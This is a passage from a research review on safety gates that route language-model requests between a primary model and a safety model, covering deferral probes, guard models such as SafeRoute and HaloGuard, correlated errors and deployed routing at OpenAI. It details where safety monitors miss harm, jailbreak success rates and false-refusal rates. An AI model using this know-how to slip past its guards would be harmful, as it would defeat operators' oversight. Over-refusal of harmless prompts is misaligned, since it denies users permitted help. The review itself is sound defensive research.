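The baseline was the routing method from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). It sends the expert a fixed share of each batch, choosing the inputs on which the safety probe is most uncertain, and averages the probe's and the expert's scores on those inputs. The probe's scores are poorly calibrated, so the method measures uncertainty by closeness to the median score rather than to 50%.

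Two conversations show how this can go wrong. One is the wrist scan report from earlier, on which the safety probe was right and the expert was wrong. The probe's score of about 5% looks certain, but many scores in the batch were also low, so the report ranked 24th of 128 by closeness to the median. With a budget of 20%, that rank was high enough to call the expert. The delegation-value probe predicted a value of −0.66, so the new system did not call the expert. The label is open to argument, because GPT-4o assigned it and a torn ligament is not a trivial injury.

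In the other conversation, a user asked how best to damage someone's car, and the assistant suggested a way to ruin the tyres. The safety probe scored this as almost certainly low-stakes. Because the score was far from the median, the conversation ranked 100th of 128 for uncertainty, and uncertainty routing left the mistake uncorrected. The delegation-value probe sent the conversation to the expert, which classified it correctly. An uncertainty score can't identify errors made with high confidence.

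The researchers measured accuracy and AUROC, the chance that a random high-stakes input scores higher than a random low-stakes one. With the strong expert and a budget of 35%, the new system beat uncertainty routing by 4.0 AUROC points and 2.8 accuracy points. Nearly all of this gain came from ranking inputs by predicted delegation value, which still led by 3.8 and 2.8 points when both methods sent the same fixed share of each batch to the expert.

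With the weak expert, the gains at the same budget were 4.4 AUROC points and 6.6 accuracy points. The table shows the average delegation value with this expert at a budget of 20%.

| Dataset | All inputs | Sent by predicted value | Sent by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | −0.147 | +0.233 | +0.140 |
| Clinical notes | −0.182 | +0.057 | −0.230 |
| Doctor–patient | −0.290 | +0.112 | −0.048 |
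| Tool use | −0.098 | +0.231 | +0.072 |

The weak expert was worse than the probe on all four datasets, but it helped on some inputs in each, and the delegation-value probe found enough of these inputs that deferring helped on average. The result for clinical notes is shaky because the average effect was negative in one of three training runs. On this dataset, uncertainty routing did worse than chance because it picked notes on which the expert was even less reliable than usual.

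The new system also stopped calling the weak expert when further calls no longer helped. It was allowed to call the expert on 80% of inputs but did so on about 35%, because the researchers had discarded thresholds that increased the calls without improving the verdicts. A fixed quota must be filled even when the calls don't help. If the quota is 100%, even a gate given the true delegation value of every input uses the weak expert's verdict on all of them.

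The predicted delegation values behind these gains correlated modestly with the true values, with a rank correlation of 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one. Predicting losses as well as gains mattered most when the expert was weak. At a 50% budget, training the probe on the full delegation value instead of a label for "probe wrong, expert right" added 3.8 accuracy points with the weak expert.

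The comparison probably favours the new method, because Pona and colleagues trained the safety probe only on synthetic conversations but trained the delegation-value probe on 1,380 labelled examples from the four test datasets. McKenzie and colleagues had found that as few as 32 examples from the target datasets clearly improved a safety probe. An operator with 1,380 labels could therefore retrain the safety probe too, which might remove some of the new method's advantage over uncertainty routing.

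### The price of a tested threshold

Pona and colleagues also reversed the problem, requiring an accuracy of at least 80% and minimising the number of calls to the strong expert. They selected one threshold with Learn then Test at 90% confidence. They selected another without a statistical test, taking the threshold with the fewest calls that reached 80% on the same data. They compared the two over 500 random splits.

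| | Tested threshold | Untested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that missed the target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Trials that returned a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of inputs sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The untested threshold missed 80% so often because the threshold that defers least while appearing to reach 80% accuracy usually has a true accuracy close to 80%, so it falls short about half the time. To pass the test with about 555 examples, a threshold needed an observed accuracy of about 82%.

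The tested method returned no threshold in a third of the trials, and the 5.6% miss rate counts those trials as successes. Among the trials that did return a threshold, about 8.5% missed the target. With the weak expert and a target of 78%, one of the simpler probes found a threshold in only 18.4% of trials, so a weak safety model can leave an operator without a certified gate.

### Experts the gate has not seen

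A gate learns how good one particular expert is. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) simulated three experts who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. The inputs formed three clusters, two that a classifier could label perfectly and one on which it could only guess. An ordinary gate, trained on the average of the three experts, applied the same rule whichever expert was available, so it deferred too much to the worst expert and too little to the best. On the ambiguous cluster, deferring to the worst expert gives 1% accuracy, while guessing would give 50%.

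The researchers' own gate also receives a *context set*, a small collection of inputs with their correct labels and the current expert's answers. A network turns this set into a description of the expert. The deferral score depends on both the description and the input, so the gate can adapt to a new expert without retraining. With 60 examples per expert, the gate never deferred to the worst expert and deferred the whole ambiguous cluster to the best. A later version gives more weight to examples that resemble the current input, so it can detect that a generally poor expert is good at recognising cars.

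In tests on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, Tailor and colleagues trained the gate with ten synthetic experts and then replaced five of them. The gain over the ordinary gate shrank as the experts' specialities became more alike.

Each new version of an operator's safety model is a new expert, and a fixed set of prompts with graded answers could serve as the context set. But harm is much rarer than a classification error. If the safety model fails on 0.4% of medication questions, a set of 60 graded answers would contain no failures about 80% of the time, so the operator would have to use prompts on which safety models often fail.

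When Tailor and colleagues gave the gate no context set, it kept almost 99% of inputs with the classifier. They call this a safe decision when the gate has no information about the expert. It would not be safe for a language model's gate, because dangerous requests would stay with the primary model.

### Experts who change after training

Tailor and colleagues left experts who change after training to future work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) takes up this problem. If an expert's accuracy varies over time, the best gate compares the classifier's accuracy with the expert's current accuracy. Tracking the change is useful only if the expert goes from better than the classifier to worse, or the reverse. An expert who becomes less accurate but remains better than the classifier should get the same inputs as before.

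The researchers simulated experts from the records of three people who had each labelled 200 images. The first person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. The second had a brief lapse, and the third declined in the second half before partly recovering. The new gate contains a recurrent network, which carries information from one input to the next. It also receives a signal showing whether the expert was right when last consulted. The table compares this gate with one that ignores time. The last column covers a test in which the expert's accuracy fell by 15 points for five steps, a change absent from training.

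| Annotator | Accuracy of gate that ignores time | Gain from tracking the expert | Gain during an unexpected drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late collapse | 90.38% | +3.32 | +2.43 |
| Brief lapse | 91.51% | +2.15 | +0.74 |
| Gradual decline | 93.93% | +0.92 | +0.15 |

When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest was within the noise. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Without any feedback on the expert's answers, the gate lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more during the unexpected drop, adding up to 0.58 points. The learned pattern could also hurt performance, as it did when sequences ran past the 50 steps used in training and the third annotator's accuracy fell by another ten points. The new gate then did 1.58 points worse than the one that ignored time.

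The same paper includes a simulation of radiologists who tire over a working week. Realistic changes in accuracy were too small to alter any deferral decision, so the researchers amplified them and describe the result as a stress test. Tracking fatigue may therefore matter less in practice than the reported rise in AUROC from 0.792 to 0.837 suggests. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models fatigue as a function of accumulated workload and reports that its gate also works with unseen experts who tire at different rates.

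A language model doesn't tire, but its failure rate changes when the operator updates it or attackers find a new jailbreak. Neither follows a daily pattern that a gate could learn. Of these tests, the unexpected drop is the closest to that situation, and tracking the expert helped less there.

The gate also gets the expert's results only on deferred inputs, so if it stops deferring to a bad expert, it has no data to show when the expert improves. The algorithm in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* avoids this by making some choices at random. In its test on 100,000 news articles, three simulated experts gradually swapped areas of knowledge, and the gate continued to pick experts who were accurate on the articles it sent them. The algorithm's schedule implies about 6,100 random choices in that test. In a safety gate, some of those choices would send dangerous-looking requests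 to the primary model instead of the safety model.

Operators of language models have a better option, because they can run the safety model in the background without showing users its answers. They can also rerun the same prompts after every update, which a doctor would not have time to do. Someone still has to grade the answers, but no user gets an answer from a randomly chosen model.

An expert with predictable errors may be worth correcting instead of avoiding. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. The paper's system learns a correction for each expert and applies it to the answers it requests. While the correction is still poor, the expert looks worse than it is, and a gate that relied on those early results might stop querying the expert before the system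 could learn the correction. The algorithm accounts for this when it estimates whether an expert is worth querying. On four test streams, it had a lower total cost than seven methods that used answers unchanged. An operator could correct a biased harm score this way, but there is no similar formula for correcting a harmful paragraph.

### Failures that both models share

In the opening example, $s$ is the safety model's harm rate on the requests that the primary model answers harmfully, not on ordinary traffic. Suppose the safety model answers 0.5% of all requests harmfully. If its failures were independent of the primary model's, $s$ would also be 0.5%, and a perfect gate would leave 0.01% of requests with a harmful answer. With $s$ at 10%, the gate leaves 0.2%. An operator who measured the safety model only on ordinary traffic would underestimate the remaining harm by a factor of 20.

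Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. For 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, after adjusting for their accuracy.

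This is a reason to worry about a safety model made by fine-tuning a copy of the primary one. For a gate, though, the relevant measure is how often both models fail on the same request, whether or not they give the same wrong answer.

Models that get a question wrong can often choose the same wrong answer, even when another model is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so a gate that always picked a correct model when there was one would have failed on only 1.6%. In a much smaller comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four were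 wrong on 6 of 46 difficult science questions, or 13%.

These tests measure knowledge, and a jailbreak works differently from a hard question, so they give little idea of $s$ for harmful requests. An operator can measure $s$ directly by collecting requests that the primary model answered harmfully, giving them to the safety model and grading the results. The grader should not be closely related to either model. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks mistakes it shares with them as correct.

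### Averaging, checking and refusing

Averaging the scores of two models halves both the damage from a bad expert and the benefit of a good one. If replacing the model's score with the expert's would change the probability of the correct verdict by $v$, averaging changes it by $v/2$. For the wrist scan report, the average of 0.05 and 1.00 is about 0.53, so the verdict would still be wrong at a cut-off of 0.5. For the car conversation, the average is about 0.5, so the verdict is undecided, whereas replacing the score would have corrected it.

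McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging helped even when the second monitor was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different errors. A probe reads activations and a monitor reads text, and this difference may matter more than whether the models come from different companies. In tests by Pona and colleagues, however, averaging with the weak expert did about as well as the probe alone, so the compute used for the expert calls brought almost no gain. Averaging also can't help when both scores are wrong in the same direction, and there is no direct way to average two written answers.

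A second check is easier to apply to text. Suppose a guard model reads every answer from the safety model and blocks 80% of the harmful ones. In the opening example, this lowers the remaining harm from 0.38% to about 0.24%. It can't go below 0.2%, because the requests that the gate missed never reach the check. Checking the primary model's answers too would lower it to about 0.08%. But if the guard also blocks 1% of safe answers, about 1% of all users would lose their answer when everything is checked. If the gate also defers 5% of harmless requests, deferred requests make up about 6.7% of traffic, and checking only those would reduce the share of users who lose their answer to 0.07%.

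The assumed 80% is probably too high if the operator also trained the safety model against this guard, because the remaining harmful answers would mostly be ones the guard misses. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes separate models that predict when the guard's verdict is wrong. These models could identify errors on datasets absent from their training. Language models with labelled examples in their prompts were more accurate than small networks that used a numerical representation of the text, but the small networks needed much less computation.

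The gate can also refuse requests that neither model handles well. In the three-request example, refusing the disguised request costs 1, slightly less than the 1.05 of keeping it with the primary model. If the gate refuses this request, defers the medication question and keeps the cleaning question, the average cost falls only from 0.77 to 0.75, but the harm rate falls from 1.13% to 0.47%. The system then meets a 1% cap on the harm rate without deferring any cleaning questions.

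This works only if the gate can distinguish the disguised request from the medication question. If the gate puts both in one bin, as in the calibration example, refusing them still gives a slightly lower loss than keeping or deferring them, but it also turns away people with real medication questions, half of whom the safety model would have helped.

A gate that chooses between the two models and refusing needs no new theory, because refusal can be treated mathematically as another expert with a known penalty. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), a doctoral thesis, proves consistency results for both refusing and choosing among several experts. The operator can also train the gate to refuse instead of adding a cut-off afterwards. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) does this for yes-or-no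 decisions by including training examples labelled as having insufficient evidence. For a safety gate, the corresponding examples would be requests that both models answered harmfully.

A fixed penalty for refusals is convenient because nobody has to grade them, but it isn't always realistic. A refusal may be a nuisance to someone asking how to mix two cleaning products, but it can harm someone in acute distress. When refusing could do harm, the operator would have to grade the refusal as carefully as the two models' answers.

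## Controlled experiments: learned gates and heuristic gates

Published safety gates can be compared by the signal they use, what their developers trained them to predict, how the developers set the threshold, and whether the decision depends on the second model's competence. For most gates it doesn't, so they can't detect when deferring would make the result worse.

Of the five gates in the table, only the one in *SafeRoute* is learned, and it defers only verdicts. The other four are heuristic. In *PrimeGuard* (Manczak, Zemour and colleagues, 2024), a language model sorts requests according to written instructions. *SafeRI* turns on an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for safety, while the model is writing. Two systems from November 2026 score an answer as it is generated. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) uses a separate guard model, while *PGuard* (Alibaba,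 2026) attaches a small guard to the primary model's computation.

| Gate | Signal | Training target | Threshold | Second model's competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRoute | Small guard's last hidden state | Small guard wrong and large guard right | One cut-off on the router's score | Partly |
| PrimeGuard | Request and written policy | None, only instructions and examples | Three categories described in words | No |
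| SafeRI | Hidden state before each token | Whether unsafe content is about to begin | Best of five values on the test benchmarks | No |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Request and answer so far | Whether the answer has become harmful | Search on the test benchmarks, with a held-out check | No |
| PGuard | Primary model's hidden states | Which of 29 kinds of risk are present | One per kind of risk, from held-out data | No |

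### A learned router between two guard models

One example in *SafeRoute* pairs a question about the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman* with an answer. The small guard, Llama-Guard-3-1B, classified the exchange as harmful, while the large one, Llama-Guard-3-8B, correctly classified it as safe. *SafeRoute* labels inputs like this one, where only the large guard is correct, as 1 and all others as 0.

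The label applied to only 5.09% of inputs in the test part of WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and answers annotated for harm. The researchers scored the guards by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged. The small guard scored 0.670 and the large one 0.705. A perfect router, using the large guard only on that 5.09%, would score 0.810. If compute is proportional to model size, this router would use about 18% of the compute needed to run the large guard on every input.

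The researchers trained a real router on the training part of the same collection. They had a language model write seven paraphrases of each example and balanced the two labels in every training batch. The router is a three-layer network that takes as input a hidden state the small guard already computes. When they gave it features from a separate text encoder instead, it overfitted severely.

The main baseline sent an input to the large guard when the entropy of the small guard's verdict was above 0.5 bits, meaning the small guard was less than about 89% confident. The table shows each method's F1 score for finding inputs with label 1. The first two rows use data of the same kind as the training data.

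| Test data | Learned router | Entropy | Entropy after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts only | 0.505 | 0.311 | 0.164 |
| WildGuardMix, with answers | 0.543 | 0.295 | 0.105 |
| ToxicChat | 0.568 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.350 | 0.417 | 0.263 |
| XSTest | 0.499 | 0.247 | 0.068 |
| HarmBench | 0.512 | 0.409 | 0.193 |

The learned router performed best on five of the six datasets, including three unlike its training data. The exception was OpenAI Moderation, which was also the only exception with a different large guard, Granite-Guardian-3-8B. In tests of the whole system with the original pair of guards, the router came close to the large guard's accuracy and added less delay than any entropy method. With Granite, entropy routing improved verdicts slightly more than the learned router on two datasets, but it added more delay.

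The last column shows that the baselines were weaker than they had to be. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of a guard's confidence scores, so with a tuned cut-off, entropy routing would make the same choices before and after scaling. The drop in that column comes entirely from keeping the cut-off at 0.5 after scaling changed the scores. The results therefore don't show how much better the learned router would perform than an entropy threshold tuned on the same training data.

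### How the router's target differs from the deferral loss

Suppose a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and using the large guard carries a penalty of $c$. The cost-sensitive loss of Mozannar and Sontag labels each input with the option that has the lower total penalty and weights the input by the difference between the two totals.

| Verdicts | SafeRoute's label | Label under the deferral loss | Weight under the deferral loss |
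|---|---|---|---|
| Only the large guard is right | 1 | Defer | $1-c$ |
| Both right or both wrong | 0 | Keep | $c$ |
| Only the small guard is right | 0 | Keep | $1+c$ |

With $c=0.05$, an input on which the large guard would introduce an error weighs 21 times as much as a tie, but the router's training loss treats the two alike. The perfect router beat the large guard by ten points of F1 entirely because of inputs on which only the small guard was right, so such inputs can't have been negligible.

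Balancing the batches also inflates the router's scores. If 5% of the original examples have the label 1, a score of 0.5 means only about a 5% chance that the large guard would correct a mistake. A cut-off at 0.5 therefore unintentionally has the same effect as a fee of 0.05.

*SafeRoute* includes a theorem that the router's loss exceeds the perfect router's by at most a constant times the square root of the share of wrong choices. The researchers expect this gap to close as the training data grow. But the label depends on the correct verdict, and two inputs that look identical to the router can have different labels. More data brings the router closer to the best possible guess at the label, but that guess may still often be wrong. Giving the router the large guard's hidden state made its choices more accurate, but it also made the system slower than running the large guard alone.

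### Routing by written instruction

Manczak and colleagues used one language model as both the primary model and the safety model, with different instructions for each role. In the safety role, it reads the request and a policy with 15 categories of harm, decides whether answering would be no violation, a potential violation or a direct violation, and writes a short tip on how to respond. In the primary role, it answers helpfully when there is no violation and politely refuses when there is a direct one. For a potential violation, the safety role reconsiders the request and writes the reply itself.

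On 1,741 prompts that violated the policy, the share of safe answers from Mixtral-8x22B rose from 60.8% to 97.0%, and its average helpfulness on ordinary requests rose from 4.17 to 4.29 out of 5. The success rate of an automated jailbreak method on 50 targets fell from 100% to 8%. The smaller Mistral-7B gained less protection, and attacks on it still succeeded 38% of the time.

The change in false refusals varied by model. On XSTest's harmless prompts, which sound dangerous, false refusals rose from 0% to 10.4% for Mistral-7B and from 12% to 20% for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. They fell from 0.8% to 0% for Mixtral, but the reported counts imply a test of 125 prompts, so this was a difference of one prompt.

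In another test, the researchers routed all of Mistral-7B's requests down the path for potential violations. Unsafe answers fell from 48 to 32 and false refusals from 13 to 5, but average helpfulness dropped from 4.01 to 3.50. Sorting the requests therefore seems to have protected helpfulness more than safety. When the prompt had no examples of how to sort requests, the share of safe answers fell from 97.2% to 84.3%.

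### Switching on a safety adapter

The gate in *SafeRI* works inside models that take images and text as input. Before each token, a linear classifier on the model's last hidden state estimates the probability that the answer is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the adapter is active for the next eight tokens, and the count restarts whenever the estimate exceeds 0.8 again. Because the model has already computed its choice for the current token, the adapter takes effect one token late.

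The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B. XSTest here rewards a model both for answering harmless prompts and for refusing dangerous ones.

| Adapter | Safety average | General ability | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 86.56 | 67.85 | 90.50 |
| Switched by the gate | 88.88 | 67.64 | 90.50 |
| Always on | 89.41 | 60.44 | 81.33 |

The gate helped mostly by avoiding unneeded interventions. Compared with leaving the adapter on, it scored half a point lower on safety and about seven points higher on general ability. The XSTest result didn't hold for every model. On Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, the score fell from 89.56 to 85.50 with the gate. That score combines harmless and harmful prompts, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the harmless ones.

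The method seems sensitive to small changes in its settings. Compared with the unmodified model, the average score across five benchmarks fell by 0.45 points at a threshold of 0.7 but rose by 1.46 at 0.8 and by 0.89 at 0.9. The researchers chose 0.8 using benchmarks that also appear in the main results, so those results are probably somewhat optimistic. Keeping the adapter on for 12 tokens instead of 8 removed the entire safety gain, which is hard to explain because leaving it on permanently gave the highest safety score.

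The researchers trained the classifier before the adapter, so it has no information about which requests the adapter handles badly.

### Guards that score an answer as it appears

The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* has 0.8 billion parameters. After each token of an answer, it estimates the probability that the text so far is unsafe. It flags the answer when this probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two consecutive tokens. The higher threshold catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches text that gradually becomes harmful. The operator can then stop the answer, send it for review or replace the rest with a safe completion. The paper doesn't test replacement, which is the only one of these options that counts as deferral.

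Across six benchmarks with 12,347 answers, the guard flagged 14.3% of the safe answers and missed 19.5% of the harmful ones. It flagged 5.4% of the safe answers to XSTest prompts. Its average F1 score was 83.6. Lenin and colleagues had searched for the thresholds on these same benchmarks, so they repeated the search on one half of each and tested on the other, which gave an F1 score of 83.3. A larger source of optimism, which this check doesn't cover, is that they built part of the training data from the guard's errors on the six benchmarks, although they screened out copies and near-copies of the test items.

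The researchers added the extra data because 98% of the harmful answers in the original training set were harmful from the first token, so a guard could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. They tested for this with 332 pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe throughout and one that turned harmful partway. The early guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, and both or neither in the rest. It typically flagged the harmful answers 40 tokens before the harm began. A gate with this flaw would defer safe answers because of their prompts, an error that reading the answer should prevent.

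Training on matched pairs corrected much of this. Relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe, without harmful counterparts, halved the false alarms but lowered the guard's recall of harmful content by 17 points.

*PGuard* takes its signal from several layers of the primary model, so no second model has to read the text. It has separate thresholds for requests and answers for each of its 29 kinds of risk. One version, attached to Qwen3.5-9B, had an average F1 score of 0.836 on requests and 0.860 on answers. On harmless test items chosen to sound dangerous, it flagged 13.7% of requests and 4.4% of answers. On ordinary harmless text, it flagged an average of 3.8% of requests and 2.5% of answers, with rates ranging from 0.5% of the simple instructions in the Alpaca dataset to 7.0% of requests from real chatbot conversations. The guard slowed the output by less than 3%.

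Of the harmful answers that *PGuard* detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. Early detection is useful, but as the matched pairs show, it can also be a sign that a guard is judging the prompt rather than the answer.

The paper also tested a cascade in which a separate reasoning guard reviewed everything the built-in guard had flagged. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, rose from 95.2% to 98.3%. The share of harmful items caught stayed at 95.2% and couldn't have risen, because the second guard reviewed only flagged items. The percentages fit a test with 62 harmful items in which the review removed two of three false alarms, so the gain in precision is uncertain. The drop in wrongly blocked Alpaca answers, from 0.215% to 0.056%, is better supported.

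### The case for heuristic gates

The strongest argument for a heuristic gate is that it needs no graded comparison of the operator's two models. Lenin and colleagues used 584,575 labelled answers to build their guard, but an operator can download the finished guard and keep it when either language model changes. Fang and colleagues trained their gate on only about 11,000 labelled instructions. A written policy and a few examples were enough for routing by instruction.

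Policies are also quick to change. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard that decides whether an AI agent should carry out an action, ask the user or refuse. Operators with different tolerance for risk can use the same trained guard and move one threshold, though according to the paper, finding a good value may take trial and tuning. A learned gate could be similarly flexible if it predicted harm and unhelpfulness separately for each model, because the operator could then change the harm penalty without retraining.

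A harm rule is easier to explain after an incident than a learned gate. A learned gate may correctly leave a dangerous request with the primary model because the safety model would fail on it too, but operators may find that decision hard to defend. Thresholds can also be misleading, though. In one version of *PGuard*, the threshold for harmful medical advice in an answer is 95% and the one for harmful legal advice is 10%. The difference probably reflects how the scores are scaled rather than a judgement that bad legal advice is more dangerous, and an auditor would have to know that.

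Speed is a weaker argument for choosing one kind of gate over the other, because a gate's speed depends on the signal it uses, and learned and heuristic gates can use the same signal. The learned router in *SafeRoute* is a small network that reuses existing features, as the fast heuristic gates do. Routing by instruction is slower because it makes the language model generate text at least twice for each request.

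Heuristic gates can also limit the effect of safety measures on ordinary users. *HiRoute* (2026) lets requests below a risk threshold bypass its safety prompting, and it refused fewer harmless requests than the other safety methods in its comparison.

### The case for learned deferral

Learning when to defer helps when the safety model handles some requests well and others badly, as Pona and colleagues found for verdicts.

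The benefit should depend on when the gate acts. If a guard could tell with certainty that a finished draft was harmful, keeping the draft would incur a loss of at least 50 under the running example's harm penalty. Deferring to almost any safety model would then be an improvement, and a plain harm rule would be close to optimal.

Flags from real guards are less reliable. Suppose that 2% of drafts are harmful and the guard has the benchmark error rates of *HaloGuard 2.0*. Only about 10% of the drafts it flags would then be harmful. If drafts are unhelpful 5% of the time, the average loss from keeping a flagged draft would be about 5.2. Deferring to a safety model that is unhelpful half of the time would be better only if that model gave harmful answers to fewer than about 9% of the flagged requests. This threshold is hard to meet on some kinds of jailbreak but easy on ordinary questions, and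 a gate trained on both models' results could learn to distinguish these cases.

*SafeDepth* (2026) may be the closest example of such training for generated text. It trains a router inside a single language model. When the model gives an unsafe answer, the method searches for routing changes at individual tokens and layers that make the complete answer safe, then trains the router to prefer them. The router therefore learns from how a switch affects the whole answer, not from a harm score. But it switches to another path through the same model rather than to a separate safety model. And because the search starts only from unsafe answers, it doesn't directly measure how often the same change would make a good answer worse.

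### The missing head-to-head test

No published experiment appears to have compared a gate trained with a consistent deferral loss against a well-tuned harm threshold in a system where a safety model writes the answer. Tests of consistent losses mostly use images, verdicts or text with a reference answer, and most safety gates that act on free text are heuristic.

Bhatti and Vaddina came closest to comparing learned and heuristic gates when they tested a router for a pool of models on 393 requests. With a random split between training and test requests, the router's harm rate was 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. When whole categories of request were held out, the router mostly stopped switching between models. In pools of two models, the tuned router used both on the held-out requests in only 0.5% of cases. The AUROC for predicting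 harm had fallen from 0.86 to 0.65. However, they compared the router with single models, not with a harm threshold, and the router predicted only harm, not helpfulness.

A decisive test would start with two fixed models that both answer every request. Graders who don't know which model wrote each answer would score it for harm and helpfulness. They shouldn't rely on a guard model that misses the same problems as the safety model. The test would then compare three gates with the same input features, network size and training requests.

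| Gate | Trained to predict | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Harm in the primary model's answer | Defer above one cut-off |
| Threshold per category | Harm in the primary model's answer | Defer above a cut-off chosen for each kind of request |
| Learned deferral | Which model has the lower cost, weighted by the difference | Defer when the score is positive |

The cut-offs for all three gates should be tuned on the same held-out requests, using the grades of both models' answers and the same harm penalty. The learned gate's cut-off could move away from zero if that lowered the loss. Tuning removes the weakness of the fixed entropy baseline. The gate with a cut-off per category matters most, because an operator could raise the cut-off in categories where the safety model is unreliable. If this gate did as well as learned deferral, a table of cut-offs would be enough and far easier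 to audit. The comparison should also include always using the primary model and always using the safety model.

The experiments should also vary the safety model. If its reliability and the primary model's helpfulness are both constant across requests, the gates should in theory perform similarly. If the safety model fails on particular kinds of jailbreak, the learned gate should do better, provided it can recognise them. Each comparison needs both a random split and a split with unseen kinds of attack, because Bhatti and Vaddina's results suggest that an advantage on familiar requests may vanish on new ones. A later version could let the gates act at every token, using Rayan and Tewari's loss, but it is simpler to start by grading whole answers.

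Comparing two trained gates requires grading only the requests on which they disagree, because the user gets the same answer on all the others. Suppose they disagree only on requests like the disguised one, which the harm threshold defers and the learned gate keeps. Grading about 30 of these would be enough to detect the difference in helpfulness. But harm is so rare that judging whether deferring reduces it enough to be worthwhile would take about 1,900, assuming the two models' failures are independent.

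## Observation of deployed systems: model switching at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both run gates on real traffic, at a larger scale than any experiment, and all of these gates appear to be heuristic. The companies' announcements, help pages and system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) describe what triggers a switch and which model takes over, and give a few rates. Combined with the cost rule, these details give a rough idea of how bad a harmful answer must be for each gate to make sense.

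### Distress in ChatGPT

By September 2025, ChatGPT had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. That month, OpenAI announced that it would use this router to send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The trigger seems to have been wider when testing began later that month, since the statement by Nick Turley that Willison quotes refers to "sensitive and emotional topics". Users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

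Turley was responding to "strong reactions" over GPT-4o, an older model. The switch overrode the user's choice of model. Someone who prefers GPT-4o's manner loses something even if the other model's answer is good, and a grader who scored only harm and helpfulness would miss that loss.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), sensitive conversations would now go to this model if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting, with the aim of giving helpful answers more quickly. The change mainly affected people who had chosen another model, such as GPT-4o, because those already talking to GPT-5 Instant would stay on it.

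OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new GPT-5 Instant with the August version. The first four rows show the share of answers that a language model judged not to break OpenAI's content rules.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
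| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy on factual questions | 46% | 44% |

OpenAI built the safety tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, so the scores are lower than they would be in ordinary use. Even so, the value of deferring to GPT-5 Instant depended on the version. In August, it would have failed nearly three quarters of the tests on delusions, psychosis and mania. A distress score based only on the user's messages would be the same in both months, even though GPT-5 Instant had changed.

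OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) comes closest to reporting a delegation value. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared answers from the new GPT-5 model and GPT-4o in difficult conversations. GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers on mental health, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide. This supports deferring such conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but even a gate that deferred every such conversation would leave about half of the undesired answers. The experts agreed only 71–77% of the time. The reported averages also don't show whether GPT-4o handled some kinds of conversation better.

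Signs of crisis are rare, so a gate that catches most of them will also make many unneeded deferrals. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a gate caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages, it would make about 22 unneeded deferrals for every correct one. OpenAI says it must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of these conversations.

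Whether 22 unneeded deferrals are too many depends on how much each one hurts the user. If the second model is about as capable and as fast as the first, the user loses little. The October change also made a sensitive trigger easier to justify, because switching from slow reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant reduced the delay.

### Suspected cyberattacks in Codex

OpenAI's second gate switches to a less capable model. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the system might automatically send requests with "elevated cyber risk" to GPT-5.2 instead.

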